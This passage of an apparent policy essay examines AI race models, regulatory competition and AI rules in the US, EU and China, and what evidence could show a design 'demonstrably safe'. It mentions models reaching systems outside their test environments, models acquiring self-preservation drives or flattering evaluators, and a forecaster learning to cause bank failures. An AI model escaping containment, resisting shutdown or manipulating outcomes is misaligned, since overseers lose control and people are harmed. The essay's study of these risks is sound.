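*D* cancels out because a state in Tan's model compares only deploying first with watching its rival deploy, and the chance of ruin is the same in both cases. It does not consider what would happen if nobody deployed. If it thought that its own restraint would lead its rival to hold back, *D* would count in full. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose before the race begins, and a large enough risk makes mutual restraint stable. He replies that the race is already under way and each side must expect the other to accelerate, but this assumes premise 3, that rivals will not follow.

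At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask what makes such an agreement hard.

In their model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike, but only while either firm is still advancing the frontier.

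A firm weighs the percentage increase in profits from a little more progress against the chance that this progress causes a disaster. Early in the race the gain is larger, so the firm continues whatever its rival does. Later the risk is larger, and the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too, because a firm that stopped alone would lose customers and still face the danger.

This problem disappears when each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped. Beyond a certain point, further progress isn't worth the risk to a firm even if its rival has stopped. Each firm knows that if it stops at that point, the other will too, so it can safely stop first. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race never goes past this point and always goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it. A greater hazard makes both limits come earlier, which is the opposite of Tan's result. The results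 differ because one firm's restraint now changes what the other does.

A long delay in learning that a rival has stopped can undo this, and both firms may then race until disaster strikes. But the delay has to be very long in Fudenberg and Koh's example. A disaster comes on average after one unit of racing, and the firms can get stuck in the race only if news takes more than fifteen units to arrive.

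Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects its rival of being a "crazy type" that would never stop, and news takes two units of time on average to arrive. With the same payoffs, if each firm thinks its rival has less than about a 9% chance of being reasonable, they always race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop at once or never stop. If they put the chance at 50%, the chance that two reasonable firms never stop is at most about 4%. The percentages depend on payoffs chosen for illustration, but they suggest that a modest amount of trust could be enough to stop the race.

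When trust is low, faster news doesn't always help, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop, and if both wait, neither stops. Information is still much more useful here than in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because it concerns what a rival has decided to do. A rule that revealed whether a lab had paused might end a race, even though revealing how capable each lab's unreleased models were might make it worse.

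### How much a common rule could gain

None of these models gives figures for real AI companies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate them for three labs in one country. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Safety research continues at a constant rate, so a lab that advances more slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

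The labs race for the same two reasons that a developer's own caution is not enough. The first is an externality, because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second is competition for a commercial prize, in which arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

| Case | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
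|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Arriving early no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule set for the labs' joint benefit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an input, and the other rows follow from the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that labs would choose to spend 50%. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the unrestricted common rule lowers it to about 4%.

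A lab that uses only 0.06% of its computing power on capability has almost stopped developing it, at least until its supply of chips has grown enormously. The rule is therefore closer to a moratorium than to the testing and disclosure bills whose costs Alexander estimated. The 12-month version is closer to something a legislature might pass, but it leaves almost a 50% chance of catastrophe.

Either cause of the race would do much less harm without the other. The risk would be 12% if the labs stopped competing for the prize but still ignored two-thirds of the danger, and 33% if they kept competing but counted all the danger they added. Gan attributes about 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule to competition when the initial risk is 75%, but 44% when it is 25%. At the lower initial risk, most of the gap would therefore come from labs ignoring part of the danger they add.

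Gan also calculates what happens if one lab slows to the common rule's pace by itself. Its rivals cut their spending on capability from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds every lab, and the cautious lab gives up much of its chance of winning the prize. But it is more than one would expect from the race-to-the-bottom argument. The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and in other cases a small slowdown by one lab makes the others go faster.

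His model leaves out foreign labs, so it measures what a national law could gain by ending a race at home but not what the country might lose to China. The omission also affects his result on open publication. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common rule's pace, but foreign labs could read the discoveries too. Gan finds that a voluntary accord American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 would not slow the race, because it doesn't limit their speed.

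### People playing the race

People may not behave as theorists' rational players would. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. A few pairs contributed only one person's choices. Each participant ran an imaginary company racing against one other company.

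In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. If both chose safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied.

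The winner could then lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option. The table shows what participants did from the second round onwards and what two players could expect to earn in a race of average length.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Points each if both always choose safe | Points each if both always choose unsafe | Unsafe choices by participants |
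|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

When the risk is 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, as in the range where Han finds over-regulation. When it is 90%, two reckless players lose almost everything, but participants chose the unsafe option more than half the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. They added the 10% group later. Its members were somewhat less careful than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so nationality may explain part of the difference.

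The clearest other pattern the researchers found was imitation. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice, depending on the analysis. But when the researchers allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

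The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. The p-value was 0.048, barely under the usual 0.05 threshold, and it rose to 0.113 when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice. Players who had just chosen unsafe took slightly less risk when they were behind. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors, but very little to the idea that falling behind causes it.

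The experiment also can't show how much competition matters overall, because every participant had a rival. A group that developed the technology alone would have provided a comparison. A setback cost only the winner's own earnings, so nobody could harm an outsider.

### Rules that benefit the firms they bind

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a safety rule isn't always a burden on whoever must obey it, though the race-to-the-bottom argument treats it as one. The paper models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can pay to make the product safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

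In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and there are no rules, each adds 0.25, the product's safety reaches 0.5, and each makes a profit of about 0.19.

Now a regulator requires the adapting company alone to reach 0.49. The builder knows its partner must meet this standard regardless, so it stops spending on safety. The adapter does all the safety work and stops at 0.49. The rule makes the product slightly less safe, raises the builder's profit to about 0.25 and reduces the adapter's almost to zero. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the adapter has this effect for any revenue split that gives both companies a share.

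Suppose instead that the regulator requires the builder to reach 0.5 and the adapter to reach 1. The product becomes twice as safe as it was before, and both companies' profits rise to 0.25. Without rules, each held back because its partner would receive half the revenue from any safety it paid for. Both would have liked to promise to spend more, but neither could trust the other to keep the promise without a rule that bound them both.

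This disproves the general claim that safety rules must hurt the firms they bind, but it doesn't answer Johnson's worry about China. The companies in this model are partners who profit from safety, unlike the rival labs in the other models, which lose by it. Still, rivals too may welcome a rule that binds all of them, as the lab employees who asked Washington for help in July seem to have thought.

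### What the models take for granted

Nearly all the race models build in a trade-off between safety and speed. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score. Han assumes that unsafe teams move faster, and the experimenters told their participants that unsafe development was one and a half times as fast. In Tan's model, the chance of success rises only with time spent on safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can make the technology safer only by stopping. None of these researchers measured how much speed a real lab gains by skipping precautions, so the models show what follows if the trade-off is steep but can't settle the dispute between Alexander and Krishnan over how burdensome safety rules are.

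Tan's model also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, a view that Arbel and Tokson dispute. In the example above, the suicide region would disappear if the loser could count on about 44% of the prize. Tan therefore proposes treaties to share the gains, but if leads are as short as Arbel and Tokson think, much of that sharing would happen without a treaty.

Finally, the players in these models generally know how dangerous the technology is and agree about it, while American officials and AI researchers plainly don't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that thinks the hazard is tiny doesn't want to stop even if its rival does, so neither better monitoring nor more trust would change its mind. An official who sees AI this way doesn't face a coordination problem, so a promise that China would stop too would give him no reason to slow down.

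## Whether competition has weakened safety rules in practice

Governments competed over regulation long before AI existed. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, trace the theory of a race to the bottom to the French statesman Jacques Necker, who outlined it in 1788. Researchers have decades of data on pollution and labour law, so they can check whether governments behave as models of the race predict. The record for AI covers only a few years, and lobbying or ideology, rather than competition, could explain much of what governments have done.

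### The theory and its critic

Regulatory competition occurs when governments set rules partly to attract firms or keep up with other countries. In the usual American version of the argument, states offer factories lax pollution limits in return for jobs and tax revenue. The argument holds that Congress must set national minimum standards because no state will risk being strict alone.

Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, attacked the race-to-the-bottom argument in 1992 and answered his critics in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997). He argues that a state competing for industry is selling the right to locate there. Competition between sellers is good for most products, so he asks why it would be bad for this one.

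He relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which each state chooses a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. A looser limit attracts investment, which raises wages, but it also dirties the air. If tightening the limit by one step would cost the average resident $200 a year in wages, but residents value the cleaner air at $300, the state gains by tightening, even if its neighbours stay lax. It keeps tightening until the wages lost from the next step would equal the value of the cleaner air. Taxes on capital end up just covering the services firms use, such as fire protection. Oates and Schwab proved that these choices are the best possible for society, essentially because the people who earn the wages also breathe the air.

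Revesz concedes that real states may depart from this model. A firm large enough to affect prices can get a state to adopt rules that are too lax, but a state that can itself affect prices can impose rules that are too strict, which would call for a national maximum. He also doubts that national standards would end the competition, since states that can't compete on pollution rules could still compete on other rules or on taxes.

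Revesz's defence of competition has an exception for harms that cross borders, though, and AI falls within it. When pollution crosses a border, one state can keep a factory's jobs while its smoke drifts into another, which Revesz calls a compelling reason for federal regulation. Federal air standards made this problem worse for a time, because a state could meet its local limits by letting factories build tall smokestacks that sent their smoke downwind. The number of smokestacks in the United States taller than 500 feet rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985.

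A reckless AI lab could harm people far beyond the state that hosts it. So even if Revesz is right about most pollution, his argument gives no reason to trust competition between governments to manage catastrophic risk. His argument applies better to local harms, such as a hospital using AI unfairly on its own patients.

### Pollution and labour standards

The political scientist David Konisky studied how strictly American states enforced federal rules on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. If states were racing to the bottom, a state would relax enforcement when the states it competes with for investment were laxer, but ignore them when they were stricter. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007) found that states clearly responded to their competitors, but not in this one-sided way. In his doctoral thesis, Konisky found that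 competition led some states to weaken enforcement and others to strengthen it.

He later got a different result with more data. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of enforcement of air pollution and surface mining rules and did find the lopsided pattern. In mining it was stronger under Republican presidents, perhaps because states expected less supervision from Washington. Competition also seems to affect how strict states allow their future rules to be. Many states forbid their environmental agencies to be stricter than federal law requires, and Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread.

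Labour standards are a closer comparison with AI because no world government can set a minimum. *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) used 17 years of data from 135 countries and found that when standards fell elsewhere, a country tended to lower its own. An earlier version of the study, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011), estimated the size of this effect in 148 developing countries. It scored countries on 37 kinds of violation, such as limits on the right to strike, and assumed that governments pay most attention to large economies. When standards elsewhere fell by one standard deviation, a country lowered its own by 3.8%.

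That is a modest effect, and most of it came from weaker enforcement. Governments kept their labour laws but stopped enforcing them, or never had the means to enforce them. A count of AI laws passed and repealed could therefore miss much of the damage from competition. Davies and Vadlamannati also point out that a race can occur even if lax standards attract no investment, as long as politicians believe that they do.

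Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi dispute earlier interpretations of such results. If a country follows its competitors both up and down, its standards will move with theirs even without a race to the bottom. So they looked only at what a country did after its competitors' treatment of workers worsened. They also identified competitors more carefully, as countries that sell similar products in large volumes. In two samples that covered most of the world over nearly three decades, they found no evidence of a race to the bottom. But they studied countries competing for export customers, whereas Davies and Vadlamannati studied countries competing for investment, so both findings could be correct.

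Competition can also stop governments from making rules at all, an effect researchers call regulatory chill. It is hard to detect because nobody records the laws that legislators decide not to propose. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi suggest testing for it indirectly by checking whether countries raise their standards once their competitors do. If so, fear of those competitors was probably part of what had held them back. For AI, chill is a bigger concern than the weakening of existing rules, because few governments have any rules on catastrophic risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI's risks were voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn them into law.

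### When strict rules spread

Sometimes other governments adopt the strictest government's rules. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Carmakers wanted to sell in California, so they built cleaner cars, and other states then adopted the same limits. Something similar happens between countries. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards* cites research by Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski linking countries' adoption of ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard, to their main export markets.

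The Brussels effect is the European Union's version, in which companies follow an EU rule worldwide because making two products would cost more. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study the politics of AI regulation, give the example of Apple, which switched its chargers to USB-C everywhere after the EU required it.

Strict rules spread most easily when they govern what a company sells and the market is too large to give up. When rules govern how a company works and it can easily move its operations elsewhere, lax rules have the advantage. In Im and McLaren's model in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, globalisation raises labour standards overall because trade makes countries richer, and richer countries choose stricter standards. But when more countries join the world economy, standards may rise or fall, depending on which countries a government is competing with.

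AI meets some of the conditions for a Brussels effect. Developers want European and Californian customers, and training a separate model for each place would be expensive. But they can release a model late in a strict market or not at all. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld their latest AI in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. A company might also train a dangerous system and use it only internally, where a rule about products wouldn't apply. Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the next few years. They expect each large power to act independently on whatever it considers strategic, and to cooperate only where the benefit is clear.

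### Washington against the states

The United States has the clearest record of officials using the race to justify fewer rules. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made companies share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Lancieri and colleagues read this order as an invitation for AI companies to move to a country with fewer rules, which also makes it harder for other governments to stay strict.

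That left regulation to the states. In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then tried to restrict state AI laws by executive order, after Congress had refused to do so through legislation. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed that December, begins with the promise that American leadership in AI will bring "dominance across many domains". The order directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

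Trump also gave reasons other than leadership. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists three separate concerns about state laws: they may be too burdensome, ideologically biased or bad for American leadership. Only the concern about leadership is the race-to-the-bottom argument.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued this at every stage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on another theory, that federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. By the end of November, the administration still had no federal statute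 overriding state laws.

By then Colorado had yielded and rewritten its 2024 Act, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department went to court over it but before any judge had ruled. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, mostly requires companies to give people notice. Butler's group said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Congress may now override state AI laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 that would do so for three years. The draft, which ran to more than 250 pages, would also add rules for the most advanced developers. According to the accounting firm EY, these include requirements for outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

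Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor, so that states could be stricter than the federal law but not laxer. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which should help her. In Revesz's terms, Trahan's floor makes sense if states competing for AI companies would be too lax, while the other sponsor's ceiling makes sense if they would be too strict.

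### The return of safety reviews

In the spring of 2026 the White House began to move toward regulation. It considered a formal government role in vetting every new model before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos from the public because of its ability to hack computer systems, OpenAI had soon matched it, and Chinese labs were racing to catch up. If fear of China determined American policy, the administration would have had reason to remove whatever rules remained.

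The order that Trump signed in June was weaker than the May draft, giving the government 30 days instead of 90 to review the most capable models. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, says that Trump put off signing the May draft after complaints from the industry and from David Sacks. Sacks had written that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" and that winning the race meant removing hurdles.

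Even so, that month the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which in effect took them off the market, and worked with the company on their security before letting them return. This is hard to reconcile with the race-to-the-bottom argument, because an administration that says it must avoid delay held back the best models of a leading American lab. But Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish its framework for evaluating models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

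The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. They agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. This includes its potential to help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.
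2. A separate team inside the company checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

This list is serious on paper and overlaps heavily with what the June draft in the House would have required by law, but nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. It also sets no standard that a model has to meet, so a company could audit a dangerous system and release it anyway. Han and his co-authors had proposed voluntary pledges with penalties for teams that break them, but the accord includes no penalties.

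*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called the "constitution" only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The "constitution" itself says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The timing suggests that Trump wanted to reassure people without slowing anyone down. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently admitted that their models had reached computer systems outside their test environments. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology. Yet the six companies accepted these commitments without a matching promise from China. That would be foolish if every safety measure helped China, and it implies that the companies expect these controls to take little time.

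Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two governments had just agreed to hold talks and set up an incident channel, but Trump's refusal makes them less likely to adopt matching rules.

### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the broadest AI statute in any large market. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices would have until August 2028 to comply.

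The Commission's practical reason for proposing the delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. The proposal was also part of a wider campaign to cut red tape, which followed a 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Both reasons are probably genuine. Without economic pressure, a government might still have delayed rules that nobody could yet follow, but it would have had less reason to present the delay as good for business.

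The proposal kept the Act's main duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce very large-scale risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025. So the delay mostly concerned discrimination and product safety, and it gives little evidence of whether Europe would give up protection against a catastrophe to keep up with competitors.

Earlier, competition had come closer to weakening the rules for general-purpose models themselves. While the EU was negotiating the Act in 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models, although the rules still passed. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, and President Emmanuel Macron warned against regulating faster than Europe's competitors. Lancieri and colleagues describe Mistral as having partly captured European regulators, meaning it moved them away from the public interest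 and towards its own.

### Rules that passed anyway

Regulatory competition should weaken safety rules most in California, which has the most AI companies to lose. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. In his veto message he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, although his main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of the risk they posed. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53.

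New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Legislators passed a version in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and lowered the maximum fine to $3 million, a trivial sum for a leading AI company. But she signed it in December 2025, shortly after Trump's order against state AI laws, when backing down would have been easy.

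California and New York both passed safety laws, though each was weaker than an earlier version of the bill. Competition for AI companies and lobbying by those companies may both have contributed to the weakening. But competition didn't produce a race to the bottom between the two states, because New York modeled its law on California's when it could have offered developers a refuge from it. This looks like a small California effect. It was possible because neither law depends on where a developer has its offices, so a company couldn't avoid either law by moving to Texas.

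China is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a country in a race can't regulate. It introduced rules for generative AI in 2023 and has required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Lancieri and colleagues also describe strict controls over training data and foreign AI systems. The government accepts these burdens, and delays like the one to Baidu's chatbot, while trying to overtake the United States.

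China's rules mostly protect political control, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat a rule meant to prevent catastrophes. Officials in Washington likewise accepted a delay to Anthropic's models when they saw a danger to national security. Governments in a race seem able to tolerate the burden of rules that protect what they already care about.

Some American legislators reject the race-to-the-bottom argument altogether. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that the bill treats as precursors, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill hasn't become law, and introducing one takes little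 effort, so it is much weaker evidence than the two state laws. Still, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

### Competition, lobbying and ideology

We can't observe which rules Washington would have kept in 2025 without competition from China, but we can look at which laws the administration attacked. If the race were its main concern, it would have concentrated on laws that slow the training of advanced models. Its best-known target was Colorado's Act, which dealt with discrimination and applied largely to businesses that use AI. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the trade commission's proposal singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" in July 2026, after the state had repealed the law. Scott Alexander would reply that such laws slow the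 adoption of AI, which is also part of the race. But concern about adoption can't explain why anyone would pursue a repealed law, while hostility to anti-discrimination rules easily can.

A case from Minnesota is even harder to connect with China. The state banned AI tools that turn ordinary photographs into nude images. xAI sued, and in August 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company, according to the left-leaning outlet Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). There may be reasonable legal objections to the ban, but it has little bearing on America's lead in AI.

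Lobbying explains other parts of the record better than competition does. The review period fell from 90 days to 30 within weeks. China's progress didn't change much in that time, but the companies and their allies had learned what the order would require and objected. Still, lobbying and competition are hard to separate here. A company that wants fewer rules for the sake of its profits is more persuasive when it talks about China, because officials care more about China than about the company's profits.

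In Lancieri and colleagues' model, a government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then choose whether to comply with the rules or evade them, the government chooses whether to enforce them, and the companies may finally leave the market. A threat to leave is more believable when another government is offering a better deal, so competition between governments gives companies more power over each of them, even if the companies never leave. Companies can also weaken rules without a change in the law. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing the EU's data protection rules.

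Regulatory competition therefore plays a larger role than one would guess from the targets in Colorado and Minnesota, though not the role politicians describe. Politicians have regulated when something frightened them enough, as Mythos did, even though they speak as if the race left them no choice. Companies have then used the race to make the rules shorter, milder or voluntary. The evidence that competition affects the strength of the rules is stronger than the evidence that it affects whether governments regulate at all.

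A safe design would also affect the three causes differently. Officials who sincerely fear delay would lose their reason to object, and companies would lose their best argument and much of their motive, but people who oppose a law because they think it is "woke" would still oppose it.

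## What "demonstrably safe" would have to mean

A safe design would change an official's mind only if the evidence for it convinced her. The legislator in the opening example heard that a research group had published one and took the news at face value. Her adviser would probably not. "Demonstrably safe" could describe anything from a mathematical proof to a good month of testing, so he would have some questions:

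- What is the system safe against?
- What kind of evidence shows it?
- Who can check that evidence?
- How capable is the system?

### What the answers have to include

The definition of a safe design leaves out misuse, but it has to cover very large accidents as well as loss of control. A system with no goals of its own can still cause many deaths, for example if engineers rely on its incorrect prediction that a dam will hold.

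The evidence that a system is safe could be a proof, a safety case, test results or a track record. A proof derives safety from stated assumptions, so anyone who accepts the assumptions has to accept the conclusion. A safety case is a looser argument that can combine proofs, tests and facts about how staff run the system. A track record is a system's history in real use, and it is a large part of why people trust aircraft.

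A track record is weak evidence that a system won't cause a rare disaster, and a new model doesn't have one. Suppose a system has run *n* times without a catastrophe, and those runs are independent and typical of later ones. We can then conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of catastrophe per run is below about 3/*n*. Three million clean runs would therefore put the limit at about one in a million. But a popular model may run billions of times, and at that rate it could cause thousands of catastrophes.

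Developers see far more of the evidence than anyone else. In October 2026 METR, one of the nonprofits whose budgets Alexander used to estimate the cost of testing, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers worked only from the company's report and that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, METR kept all its conclusions, and METR expects different terms in future. Still, a regulator could reasonably ask for more, and a Chinese ministry deciding whether to trust an American lab certainly would. A proof has an advantage because a hostile reader can check every line, but that reader would still need access to the data centre to confirm that the system running there is the one in the proof.

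Capability matters because any system is safe if it is weak enough. A model that can't write working code can't break into a power grid. Evidence from a weak model may not hold for a stronger one, and safety evidence would affect the race only if it covered models as strong as the ones developers are competing to build.

### Two hard cases

Suppose researchers prove that a system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, provided that some assumption *A* is true. Nobody can check *A*. The proof then gives

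chance of catastrophe ≤ 1/1,000,000 + chance that *A* is false.

Even if the proof is flawless, someone who is 90% confident in assumption *A* can conclude only that the risk is no higher than about 10%. Officials who disagreed about the system will still disagree, but about *A*. The proof is useful because it shows researchers which assumption to work on, but the system isn't demonstrably safe until somebody finds good evidence for *A*.

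Suppose a system only answers questions, and does so completely safely. Someone then wraps it in a short program like Auto-GPT, which acts on its answers. The system hasn't changed, but it is now part of an agent that may pursue its goal in ways nobody wanted.

A safety claim therefore has to cover the whole system that people run. A developer that keeps the predictor on its own servers can control which programs use it and make a safety case for that arrangement. If it releases the predictor for download, it can no longer make that case, because anyone can write the short program.

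### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

Bengio's Scientist AI is the leading candidate for a safe design. He launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for its safety. The paper attributes much of the danger to the way developers train today's models. A model first learns to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the answers that evaluators prefer, which can teach the model to flatter evaluators. Either step can produce "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified.

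Scientist AI would estimate probabilities instead. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after starting with a wide range of possible explanations and giving more weight to those that fit the evidence. In symbols, the target is

*P*<sub>n</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *P*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*, *D*<sub>n</sub>),

where *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context, *P*<sub>0</sub> is the starting set of probabilities and *D*<sub>n</sub> is the training data. An honest predictor, in this sense, is one that reports its best approximation of *P*<sub>n</sub> whatever the effect of the answer. It can still be wrong.

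Before training begins, LawZero would use software to turn every source into one of two kinds of record. Measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would go in as facts. Almost everything else would go in as a record that somebody said it, with the source and the date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. An ordinary language model learns to produce text like this, while Scientist AI would learn that the society wrote it.

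A system trained only on such records might know a lot about what people say and little about the world. To avoid this, whenever a record has the form "A said X", training would make the predictor consider "X is true" as one possible explanation. A single fact can explain many records more simply than a separate explanation for each. For example, if a chemical is poisonous, that explains warnings in several languages, hospital admissions and laboratory measurements. The predictor should therefore do better by working out what is true. A user could then ask how likely it is that the Earth is accelerating upward and get a different answer from the one a member of the society would give.

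This works only if the model learns the ordinary meaning of "X is true" during training, even in subjects where almost all the data consists of things people said. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption to test experimentally. They also specify what the software that rewrites the data must do, but not how to build it.

LawZero would also change what training rewards. A company might train a forecaster by publishing its predictions about banks and rewarding the ones that come true. A prediction that a bank will fail can start a run on that bank, so the forecaster could learn to cause failures even though nobody asked it to do harm.

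Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data, and its score would depend only on how close its answers came to *P*<sub>n</sub>. The consequences of using an answer could not affect that score or the choice between saved versions of the model. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance. If a bank failed after a forecast, the failure could go into the data for a later model, but only as one more event to explain.

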